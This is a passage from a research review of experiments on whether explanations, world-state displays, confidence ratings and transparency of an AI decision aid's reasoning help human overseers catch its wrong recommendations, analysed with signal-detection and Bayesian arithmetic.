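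### A direct comparison on Mars

Srivastava and Feigh compared the two approaches in the Mars-landing task, using data from 180 participants in four groups. One group saw only the route charts and the recommendation. The other three also saw the world state, an explanation, or both. The computer's recommendation was again right in 60% of landings.

The explanation was a single sentence shown with the recommendation. One example described the heating as risky and the acceleration and landing figures as particularly bad.

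People who got an explanation and people who saw the world state both made about 80% of their final decisions correctly, compared with about 70% in the control group (F(3, 172) = 8.8, p < 0.0001). The three groups with extra information (the explanation, the world state, or both) did not differ significantly from one another. Extra information of any kind made the task more mentally demanding, and the world state was slightly more demanding than the explanation. People's stated trust in the computer did not differ significantly between the groups.

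People who got only an explanation switched to the computer's answer slightly more often than people who had seen the world state. Srivastava and Feigh conclude from this that showing the world state is better at reducing over-reliance. They report p < 0.0001 for F(3, 172) = 3.47, but that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.02, so the statistical support is weaker than it looks. The test also compares all four groups at once, so it does not establish a difference between these two.

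As in the earlier experiments, switching more often does not necessarily mean relying too much. People in the explanation-only group saw the explanation only after their first decision, so they made that decision with no more information than the control group and probably had more mistakes to correct.

Over-reliance shows up in the final decisions, and two averages are enough to calculate it. With H for the hit rate and CR for the correct-rejection rate, this computer gives:

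accuracy = 0.6H + 0.4CR

agreement = 0.6H + 0.4(1 − CR)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives:

CR = 0.5 + (accuracy − agreement) / 0.8

Two groups with the same final accuracy and final agreement must therefore have rejected the same share of wrong recommendations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanation and world-state groups, and final agreement did not differ significantly across the four groups (p = 0.11). So there is no good evidence that people were more likely to accept wrong advice with explanations than with the world state. Srivastava and Feigh also conclude that the world state was better for learning where the computer fails, but again report no measure of that learning.

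### Why the tie is hard to interpret

The experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Srivastava and Feigh do not give the size of each group, but 180 people in four groups is an average of 45, and each person saw only four wrong recommendations. With samples this small, chance alone could separate two groups' correct-rejection rates by about ten percentage points.

Srivastava and Feigh also took the control and world-state data from their earlier work and added new data for the two explanation groups, so the groups did not come from a single randomised experiment. This doesn't affect the comparison between the world state and the control group, but the world-state and explanation groups were recruited in different rounds. If the later participants were more careful, or the later training videos clearer, the explanations would look better than they were.

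Each display also came with a hint that a real system might not provide. The world state came with the computer's verdict on the risk, which was always correct. The hint in the explanations was the choice of charts. Srivastava and Feigh wrote the explanations by hand, citing two or three charts that supported the recommendation when it was right and two or three that contradicted it or were ambiguous when it was wrong.

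If the computer recommends landing and cites an acceleration chart whose curve enters the zone shaded as dangerous, a participant could catch the error with the rule "reject the advice if the reasons don't fit", without understanding much about landings. An earlier experiment cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such rules work, since inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. But an AI that can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer will often give reasons that fit.

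In the Mars study, world-state displays did about as well as an unusually revealing kind of explanation. That is moderately encouraging for the displays, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would compare with the explanations real systems produce.

### Evidence or explanation in fact-checking

Fact-checking offers a similar comparison, because people can read the relevant passages for themselves. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers check claims using either passages retrieved by a search engine or a language model's explanations. People relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Having the model argue both that the claim was true and that it was false reduced this over-reliance, but people still did not do significantly better than those who used the search engine. Si and colleagues conclude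 that explanations may not reliably replace reading the passages.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people read a claim, an AI's verdict and its certainty, and could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. Some also got a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. They then chose to use the verdict or to call for more research. They overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed. These are people's own reports of what helped, so they are only indirect evidence about the errors people caught.

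In the pilot study, Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit. People often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, because they could answer without it. The researchers had to change the question and add a five-minute limit to make people consider the AI's verdict. An overseer with enough facts, skill and time may not need the recommendation, but organisations usually buy decision aids because their staff lack at least one of these.

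### What explanations add when people already have the facts

In most experiments on explanations, unlike the Mars one, every participant can see the whole case. These experiments test whether an explanation helps people who already have the facts. The equivalent comparison in the Mars experiment is between the group that got both the world state and an explanation and the group that got only the world state.

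Bansal and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments because they doubted the earlier evidence for explanations. In the earlier studies, the AI was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. In such a study, an explanation can raise the team's score just by persuading people to follow the AI, and the AI would still do better alone. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that the team had a realistic chance of beating both.

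The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some people worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted text, and for the LSAT questions it was a short written argument.

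People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence alone. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the reasons for its answer were right 88% of the time (p = 0.24). The averages hide two opposite effects: on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, this looks like a shift in response bias towards accepting the AI's answer, with little or no gain in sensitivity.

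The book reviews were an exception, since explaining the AI's answer there improved participants' accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who had seen the AI make obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less. Many participants reported ignoring the AI on this task.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to make people more careful by showing reasons for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with the doubtful recommendations, but the human-AI team's accuracy did not improve significantly. In each set of reviews, the AI was right on 18 of the 25 cases where its confidence was low, so people who were wary of all its advice on those cases would reject more good advice than bad. Explanations written by an expert did no better than the AI's own.

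More recent evidence is similar. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. In data from 7,706 participants, people who got an AI's answer and an explanation did better than people who got only the answer, by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores on a task have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that is a gain of about one point. The benefit was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The ten-point gain on Mars is far larger than any of these benefits, which is another reason to suspect that the handwritten explanations in that study were unusually helpful.

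A meta-analysis of accuracy cannot show whether people caught more errors, but *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) looked at right and wrong advice separately. In the study, 320 people saw an AI's prediction of a person's income bracket or school result, along with a table of facts about that person. Three-quarters of the participants also read an explanation written by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they had none (p = 0.03), and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions.

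Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern with 240 people who judged used-car prices. An AI assessed each car once from its photographs and once from its specifications, then combined the two assessments into one piece of advice. Some participants could also see the separate assessments. When the two agreed, these people followed the advice more, whether or not it was right. When the two disagreed, seeing them made no difference to people's decisions. Agreement between two sources is often a good sign, though not in this study, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both cases. Written explanations also made people follow the advice more, and they did improve accuracy, but people can become more accurate just by agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right.

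Studies of clinicians report more favourable results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, found that AI with explanations improved diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies. But most of these studies compared doctors before and after they got help, so the improvement includes the effect of the AI's answer. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), another review, found that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Explanations sometimes reduced their trust in error-prone systems, and occasionally made them accept more wrong advice.

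Explanations may work better when people find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies and compared each human–AI team with either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse where people got explanations but no feedback. They did 0.30 better where people got both, although the true difference could be zero. Only 10 of the studies gave any feedback and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. Feedback is not enough by itself, because Bansal and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues both gave it after every decision.

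### When people can check the explanation

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose a simple reason why most explanations fail. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that the person can use it to check the answer. Their clearest example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way out, and the person would have to solve the maze to know whether this is true. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it in a few seconds and see whether it goes through a wall. (This works better in one direction. A path through a wall shows that the AI's reason is bad, but there may still be another way out.)

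Typical explanations list the factors that most influenced the AI, but people can rarely use those to check its answer. The AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as when it judges a film review positive and highlights the enthusiastic opening, but the review ends in disappointment. It can also be right for a bad reason. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, the doctor learns that its reasoning is faulty, but still has to find out whether the patient has cancer.

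Fok and Weld classify 29 results from earlier studies. In five, people could use the explanation to check the answer, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. The remaining three, two of which come from Bansal and colleagues, are unclear because teams did just as well without explanations. The pattern is striking, but it would be more convincing if someone who did not know the results had decided which explanations were checkable.

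Fok and Weld's decision to count written arguments for LSAT answers as uncheckable now looks doubtful. Cohen, Feng and colleagues found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) that such arguments can help a great deal. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with an AI that was right on six. "Errors corrected" is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one, which is harder than just rejecting them.

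| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, so they had not simply become more agreeable. They were also the only group to beat the AI's 60% accuracy. The gain in accuracy is large enough to take seriously even with 20 people per group. The gain in corrected errors is less certain because each person saw only four errors. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for both results, so one of the two figures is probably a copying mistake.

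Bansal and colleagues cut the expert explanations to two sentences at most and wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. The language model's explanations may have been easier to check against the question. When Cohen and colleagues tried language-model explanations on visual puzzles, people corrected only 16% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not quite significant (p = 0.055). A verbal argument is harder to check against a grid of shapes than against a written passage, which a reader can compare with it line by line.

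Fok and Weld's argument also reduces the contrast between context and explanation, because a world-state display is another way to let people check an answer. It might explain the tie in the Mars task. The explanations there referred to the route charts, which every participant could see, so people without the world state could still check the computer's reasons. The explanations did not mention the satellites or the weather, so they did not help people read the world state, which may be why people who got both did no better.

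An explanation can be more useful if it points to the fact that needs checking. Suppose the CT tool shows Adams the caption "bright area beside the left ventricle, probably fresh blood". She can't tell blood from calcium from the caption alone, but she now knows where to look. If the scan from two years ago is on the same screen, she can find the same spot in seconds. She sees that the patch was already there, so she rejects the recommendation. With the old scan alone, she might have spent minutes comparing dozens of images, or not compared them at all.

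The same caption would not help if the tool had missed a second bleed elsewhere in the brain, and it could do harm if Adams stopped looking after dealing with the marked patch. Bansal and colleagues describe this risk with the reviews, where a reader could stop at a highlighted first sentence and miss the negative ending. An explanation directs attention to what the AI used, so an overseer also has to look at the rest of the case to catch errors caused by something the AI ignored.

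## Does showing how the system used the situation help people catch its errors?

An overseer who can see all the facts a system used may notice what it ignored by comparing them with the facts of the case. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have tested this in a series of experiments in which people direct drones, driverless ground vehicles and crewless boats. Participants can always see the whole situation on a map, and the researchers vary how much of the decision aid's calculation appears beside it. The Mars-landing experiments instead varied whether people saw the conditions at all.

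### One mission, step by step

The participant has to send one of two vehicles to a search area. Each vehicle has three scores: how long it would take to get there, how easily outsiders could discover it, and how much fuel it would use. Lower is better for all three, and their weights vary by mission. With weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, one score mostly decides the choice, but with 45%, 45% and 10%, the participant has to compare the vehicles on two.

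The map also shows four symbols for environmental factors such as rain or traffic. Each symbol's label shows which score the factor affects and by how much. A factor counts only if it lies on a vehicle's route, and a separate panel lists all four in words.

An aid called the Recommender does this sum and proposes one vehicle as Plan A. The participant accepts Plan A or picks the other vehicle, Plan B. The simpler display has a table showing only how much weight the aid gave each score. The fuller display also shows which vehicle the aid rates higher on each score, with bar charts showing how it worked this out. Each bar has symbols above it for the factors the aid took into account, with the amount it added or subtracted for each. In the SAT model, the simpler display is roughly Level 1, and the fuller one adds Levels 2 and 3.

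Suppose, with invented numbers, that time has a weight of 80%. The ground vehicle needs 30 minutes and the drone 38, but rain on the ground vehicle's route is marked as adding 14 minutes. That brings the ground vehicle to 44 minutes, so the drone is better. The Recommender doesn't account for the rain and proposes the ground vehicle.

A participant with the simpler display can catch this only by redoing the sum. A participant with the fuller display can see that the map shows rain on the route, but that there is no rain symbol above the ground vehicle's bar, which still reads 30. They then only have to check whether 14 minutes would change the answer.

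That last check is necessary because some of the aid's errors are harmless. If the rain had added only 4 minutes, the ground vehicle would still have been faster, so the advice would have been right. The researchers put harmless errors into some missions with correct advice so that people could not just reject every plan with a mistake in its chart.

### More good advice accepted, no more bad advice caught

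Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave this task to 131 students. Each completed 100 missions with each display, had up to 25 seconds per mission, and found out afterwards whether the aid had been right. It was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw how confident the aid was. These are the results for the 64 who did not:

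| | Simpler display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (right advice accepted) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Correct-rejection rate (wrong advice rejected) | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.29 | 2.58 |

(A summary table in the paper gives the hit rates the other way round, but this contradicts the paper's detailed results and its statistical tests.)

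In every 100 missions, people accepted about 68 of the 75 right recommendations with the fuller display, compared with 64 with the simpler one. They caught about 18 of the 25 wrong ones with either display. Their accuracy rose from about 82% to 86.5%, and all the improvement came from missions when the aid was right.

People became better at telling good advice from bad without catching more of the bad. The fuller display made right recommendations look more convincing, which moved the two bell curves further apart and so raised sensitivity (d′). But people also became readier to agree, which cancelled the improvement they could have made in rejecting wrong recommendations. By the usual formulas, if their bias had stayed at −0.23 while their sensitivity rose to 2.18, their correct-rejection rate would have gone up by about six percentage points.

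The lack of improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all 131 students, each display was tested on more than 3,000 wrong recommendations, compared with 360 in the Mars experiment with the fallible computer. With that many, a gain of more than a few percentage points would probably have shown up. The students also had room to improve, since they still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations.

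The same 64 students might have caught more of the aid's errors by ignoring its recommendations. In 20 practice missions with no recommendations, they chose the right vehicle 84% of the time. Someone who judged every mission that well without the aid would reject about 84% of its wrong recommendations. The comparison is rough, because the aid's errors always involved an environmental factor and those missions may have been harder than average. Still, it suggests that the advice led some people to choose wrongly when they would have been right on their own, and that showing them what the advice was based on did not prevent this.

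The fuller display had no detectable effect on the correct-rejection rate, although Tatasciore and colleagues write that it affected every outcome they measured. It did make people faster, lower their reported workload, and raise their trust and their ratings of the system's usability. A team that tested a display only on speed, workload, trust and accuracy would find an improvement on all four and might never notice that the correct-rejection rate had not detectably changed.

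Tatasciore and Loft used the same kind of task in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Tatasciore and colleagues report similar results from that experiment and another from the same laboratory: people's sensitivity rose, mostly because they accepted more good advice, and so did their bias towards agreeing.

### Does it help to know how confident the system is?

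The other 67 students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each plan. They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, whichever display the students had.

People did use it, though. They accepted more of the highly confident advice, both right and wrong:

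| Aid's confidence | Right recommendations (per 100 missions) | Wrong recommendations (per 100 missions) | Hit rate | Correct-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat (60%) | 30 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Highly (90%) | 45 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

Students who saw the confidence ratings caught about 15 of the 20 errors that came with the lower rating and about 3 of the 5 that came with the higher one. Their total of 18 out of 25 was the same as that of students who had no confidence information. The ratings changed how willing students were to agree with the advice, but not how well they could tell right from wrong (d′ was 1.87 for the less confident advice and 1.80 for the more confident, a difference well within chance).

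To make as many correct decisions as possible, people should have responded to the confidence labels more strongly. In the simple signal-detection model, the best cut-off (c) for "somewhat confident" advice is about −0.22, and people's average was −0.23. For "highly confident" advice, the best cut-off is about −1.2, but people only went to −0.53, so they were too suspicious of it. With the better cut-off, though, they would have caught fewer than 40% of the highly confident errors instead of 64%. An organisation that has people check the aid's advice to catch its highly confident errors should therefore not want them to use the cut-off that maximises correct decisions.

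Showing an aid's confidence can help people more when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots dealing with ice in flight. The aid in that experiment was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low. Pilots who saw its current confidence accepted less wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many of them said they always went against low-confidence advice, which worked well because that advice was usually wrong, but it also meant rejecting the 25% that was right. In the vehicle task, even the less confident advice was right more often than not, so always going against it would not have worked.

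Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found no benefit from confidence ratings either. In their second experiment, 56 students used advice from an aid called Caskade to steer a simulated ship away from a collision. About three-quarters of the turns Caskade recommended were right. Half of the students saw a percentage showing how confident Caskade was. They accepted 61% of its wrong advice, while the students who saw no rating accepted 51%. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

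The ratings were not very informative. They ran from 65% to 80%, while Caskade's real accuracy went from about 59% on the hardest problems to 100% on the easiest. A student who saw "78%" could not tell that advice with this rating was never wrong. The ratings were also partly redundant, because they were lower on harder problems, where the students as a whole already followed the advice less (64%, compared with 81% on easy ones). Pharmer and colleagues think the students had learned from feedback that Caskade was less reliable on hard problems.

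A simpler intervention in the first experiment looks more promising. An international rule of the sea says that a ship in this position should normally turn right and pass behind the other one. Pharmer and colleagues built this rule into Caskade and told 72 students in advance that its advice took the rule into account. These students followed correct advice to turn left more often than students in an earlier experiment whose algorithm lacked the rule (61% instead of 48%), and they accepted wrong advice less often (68% instead of 85%). If the effect is real, a sentence or two of training improved people's response to both right and wrong advice, which the bar charts and confidence labels did not. But the two experiments had different participants and algorithms, and each student in the newer one saw only four wrong recommendations, so the result is only a lead worth following up.

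### Experiments in which people rejected more wrong plans

The best evidence for reasoning displays comes from IMPACT, a US military research project on how one operator can direct many vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people carry out missions with an agent that offered a first and a second choice of plan. The display showed the basic plan alone, the plan with the agent's reasoning, or both of these with the agent's predictions and their uncertainty. Performance improved with each addition, but workload and response time did not increase. In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues report that participants in these studies accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones.

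In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment in which participants defended a base with a mixed team of vehicles. People again made more correct choices when they saw more of the agent's reasoning. But as in the Australian experiments, correct choices could increase without people rejecting any more bad plans.

The IMPACT displays showed which particular facts were uncertain, such as how fog might affect a vehicle's speed, so people knew what to look into, which a single confidence rating would not have told them.

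One reason the displays exposed more wrong plans in IMPACT than in Australia may be how often the system failed. Mercado and colleagues' agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, which gives people good reason to read its reasoning closely. Its errors also came from outside information, such as the commander's intent or fresh intelligence, so participants could look for a missing consideration, which may be easier to notice than a wrong number in a bar chart. But each person saw only three wrong plans with each version of the display, so the result could be partly luck.

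At least one experiment seems to have found the opposite effect. In 2021 Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues tested an earlier vehicle task with an aid also called the Recommender. Tatasciore and colleagues report that more transparency increased automation bias, lowered the correct-rejection rate and reduced sensitivity in that experiment. Van de Merwe and colleagues list the same experiment as evidence that transparency improves decisions. The two accounts may refer to different comparisons within the experiment. But Loft worked on both the experiment and the later Tatasciore paper, which describes it unfavourably, so it would be rash to count it as a success.

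### A plausible explanation can replace checking

A careful participant can compare the fuller display in the vehicle task with the map and find the aid's mistakes. A busy participant can instead glance at the green borders that mark the better vehicle, see that the arithmetic looks tidy, and accept the aid's advice. This is faster and gives the right answer whenever the aid is right.

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) directly measured how often people checked an aid's advice. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but lost a little money each time. They used the calculator less when they could see more of the aid's reasoning, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, since people saved effort without losing accuracy. That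 is reasonable if the display already gave people the information they would have got from the calculator, but less reassuring if the overseer is there to provide an independent check.

When a decision carried a larger financial risk, people verified the advice more often and rejected more of the wrong recommendations, though their workload was also higher. One might have hoped for the same effect from the display. This suggests that people could have found many of the errors they missed, but that looking did not seem worth the trouble.

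People also see less reason to check a system that has a good record. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people an aid that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of missions. Everyone saw the aid's final scores, and half also saw how it had calculated them. Among those who saw the calculation, people with the less reliable aid rejected 76% of its wrong plans, and people with the more reliable aid rejected 65%. People who had the more reliable aid but didn't see the full calculation rejected 67%, so seeing it did not protect people from the complacency that a good record encourages.

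Lack of time does not explain this. Participants had a minute per mission, and those with the full calculation took about 14 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 18 for the others. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with the reliable aid looked less closely at the display, but note that they may have looked at it without understanding it. Tracking people's eye movements would help show which happened.

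Showing the full calculation had no detectable overall effect on correct rejections. Tatasciore and colleagues describe the 2023 result as suggesting that it may have helped a little with the less reliable aid. That would fit the IMPACT findings, where the agent was wrong about as often as this aid. But the test of whether the display's effect depended on the aid's reliability was not significant (p = 0.12).

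The 2023 paper has a stronger result for good advice. People had a lower hit rate with a less reliable aid when they saw only the final scores, but not when they saw the full calculation. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevents underreliance on a system with a poor record, but their definition of a hit makes this uncertain. Participants also had to report whether the aid's information was accurate, and a right plan counted as a hit only if they got that question right too. Someone who accepted a right plan but missed a harmless error in the chart was therefore counted as failing. Seeing the calculation made the extra question much easier to answer, so some of the improvement may not come from people rejecting good advice less often.

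### What if the system shows its calculation but gives no advice?

If advice discourages people from examining the display, one remedy is to remove the advice. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students complete 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. One group had only the map, another also had the system's final scores, and a third had the final scores and the full calculation. Without a recommendation, the charts are a processed version of the situation that people can use to decide for themselves.

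People got 89% of missions right with the recommendations and 85% without them, even though the system was right only 82.5% of the time. Those who had both a recommendation and charts did best, at 91%, compared with around 85% for those who had a recommendation and only the map (an estimate from the averages and group sizes). So seeing how the system had used the situation gave some help even to people who could already see all of it.

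There was slight evidence that advice makes people less attentive. After each mission, the two groups with charts had to say whether the information in them was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it is small compared with the four-point gain in accuracy that came with the recommendation. They knew the question was coming, so they had a reason to check the charts in both conditions. The difference might be larger among people who don't expect to be asked.

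Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the charts improved decisions only when a recommendation accompanied them, but their data don't quite support this. The improvement was statistically significant only with recommendations, yet the difference between the two improvements was not significant (p = 0.28). The charts may well help somewhat in both cases. The experiment is evidence against the idea that people will use a system's analysis much better when it doesn't tell them what to do.

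When people saw recommendations, the charts raised their sensitivity and made them more inclined to agree. The paper's main text does not separately report how often people accepted right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. In the 2024 experiment, the same combination of higher sensitivity and more agreement left the correct-rejection rate flat.

People took about 14 seconds to make a correct decision with only the map, about 16 with the full calculation, and about 20 with just the final scores. The final scores probably took longer to use than the full calculation, despite showing less information, because people can't check a score of 44 minutes without redoing the sum, but they can quickly check "30, plus 14 for rain" against the map. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about explanations that people can check.

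### What the reviews can and can't settle

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a report for the Australian defence department, reviewed the first five studies of these displays. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved people's performance, but in some studies adding more information made it worse. Only one study measured situation awareness. Showing reasoning and predictions improved it, but there was no improvement when the display also included uncertainty.

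Van de Merwe and colleagues grouped 17 experiments available by 2021 according to what the person had to do. People responded to a system's proposals in six, supervised a system and stepped in when necessary in five, and only watched in six. The results were mostly favourable, with little or no extra workload, when people responded to proposals or supervised, and unclear when they only watched.

The review has less evidence about catching errors than its conclusion suggests. In their discussion, van de Merwe and colleagues say that three of the proposal experiments found better rejection of wrong proposals. But in the results, they report rejections separately for only one of these and give overall accuracy for the other two. They also note that in one proposal experiment, airline pilots checked the suggested plans less when the display was more transparent, much as Loft and colleagues' participants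 did with the calculator.

The experiments in the review also leave the theory behind the SAT model largely untested. Nine of the 17 measured situation awareness, with mixed results, but only one of those nine involved responding to proposals. It found an improvement on one standard measure and none on another. So hardly anyone has checked whether reasoning displays that help people judge advice do so by improving situation awareness.

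Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people with no expertise in the task, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Several papers reported so few statistics that van de Merwe and colleagues could not pool the results.

The best-known work with experts is Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), which tested licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two experiments, the control-room screens displayed the automation's activity beside the equipment it controlled, or the automation announced it aloud. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators with this information responded faster, detected more abnormal readings and reported less workload. In the third experiment, an automated agent ran the whole plant and extra screens displayed its activities. Operators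 with these screens detected fewer abnormal readings and verified less information than those without. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra screens drew attention away from the plant, and that operators could not follow both at once. A display of the system's reasoning can therefore make people worse at seeing the situation if the two compete for their attention.

Attempts to calculate an average effect have produced different results. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, combined experiments on both normal operation and failures of the automation. Pharmer and colleagues, who share an author with the meta-analysis, describe the effect it found on accuracy as large, then later in the same paper as small to medium. They also report that transparency made people depend more on the automation.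 Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The displays and tasks vary so much that an average may not mean much. None of these figures is an estimate of how many more errors people catch.

The pooled results can't show whether raw data or the system's reasoning helps people more. Sargent and colleagues' category of transparency includes displays of the raw data behind the advice, confidence ratings, and instructions about how the algorithm works. Van de Merwe and colleagues left out displays that only show the environment, but some of the displays they included show both the environment and the system's reasoning. In one, the screen for a robot that accompanies soldiers added hazards and environmental constraints along with the robot's uncertainties. People understood the situation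 better and were better at predicting what would come next, but those hazards are facts about the world as well as part of the robot's reasoning. Every experiment in the review also added information in layers, so nobody saw the later layers without the earlier ones.

The vehicle experiments come closest to separating the effect of showing the situation from the effect of showing the system's reasoning, because the map stays the same while the calculation varies. They show what seeing the reasoning adds for people who already have the facts, but they don't test the reasoning on its own. There is a good argument that it would be much less useful alone for finding omissions. A participant with the bar charts but no map would see a ground vehicle listed as needing 30 minutes and notice nothing wrong with that figure.

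## Does it matter whether the overseer sees information the AI lacks?

In the vehicle experiments, participants could catch the Recommender's mistake because the map showed rain that the Recommender had left out of its sum. The mistakes a display can expose depend on how the facts it shows relate to the facts the AI used. For Adams, the emergency doctor with the CT scan, the two could relate in three ways.

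If the overseer sees only the images that the AI analysed, she can catch errors of interpretation, such as calcium mistaken for fresh blood, unless the images mislead her in the same way. But she has no way to catch an error that comes from something the images don't show.

If she also has the old scan, which the tool never received, she can use it to discover that the tool is wrong about this patient, even if the tool interpreted its own images sensibly.

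Or suppose the scanner has drifted out of calibration and makes old calcium look like fresh blood. The fault corrupts both the tool's input and the picture on Adams's screen, so the picture supports the wrong recommendation. Studying it more closely would only make her more confident in that recommendation. To catch the error, she needs evidence that didn't come from the scanner, such as an examination of the patient.

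In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) use "information asymmetry" for differences in what a person and an AI know, and "capability asymmetry" for differences in how well they use the same facts. They point out that either one can have information the other lacks. A driver can't see the data from a car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. If the driver disagrees with the car, the reason may be that the car has better information.

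### What does a noticed conflict mean?

When an overseer thinks the facts on the screen don't fit the AI's recommendation, either the AI or the overseer is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of each.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Adams notices a conflict in 80% of cases where the tool is wrong and in 10% of cases where it is right. If the tool is wrong in a share e of all cases, then:

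P(wrong | conflict) = 0.8e / [0.8e + 0.1(1 − e)]

The table applies this to 1,000 recommendations. For a task with two possible answers, its last column gives the accuracy of a doctor who rejects the advice at every conflict and accepts it otherwise.

| Tool's error rate | Conflicts where the tool is wrong | Conflicts where the tool is right | Chance that a conflict means an error | Tool's accuracy alone | Accuracy with the doctor |
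|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 320 | 60 | 0.84 | 60% | 86% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 0.67 | 80% | 88% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 0.47 | 90% | 89% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 0.30 | 95% | 89.5% |

Adams is equally good at telling right advice from wrong in every row, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.1. She raises the worst tool's accuracy by 26 percentage points but lowers the best tool's by 5.5, because 95 of the 135 conflicts she notices with the best tool come from her own mistakes. In this example, a conflict is more likely to come from the tool's error than from hers only if the tool is wrong more than one time in nine.

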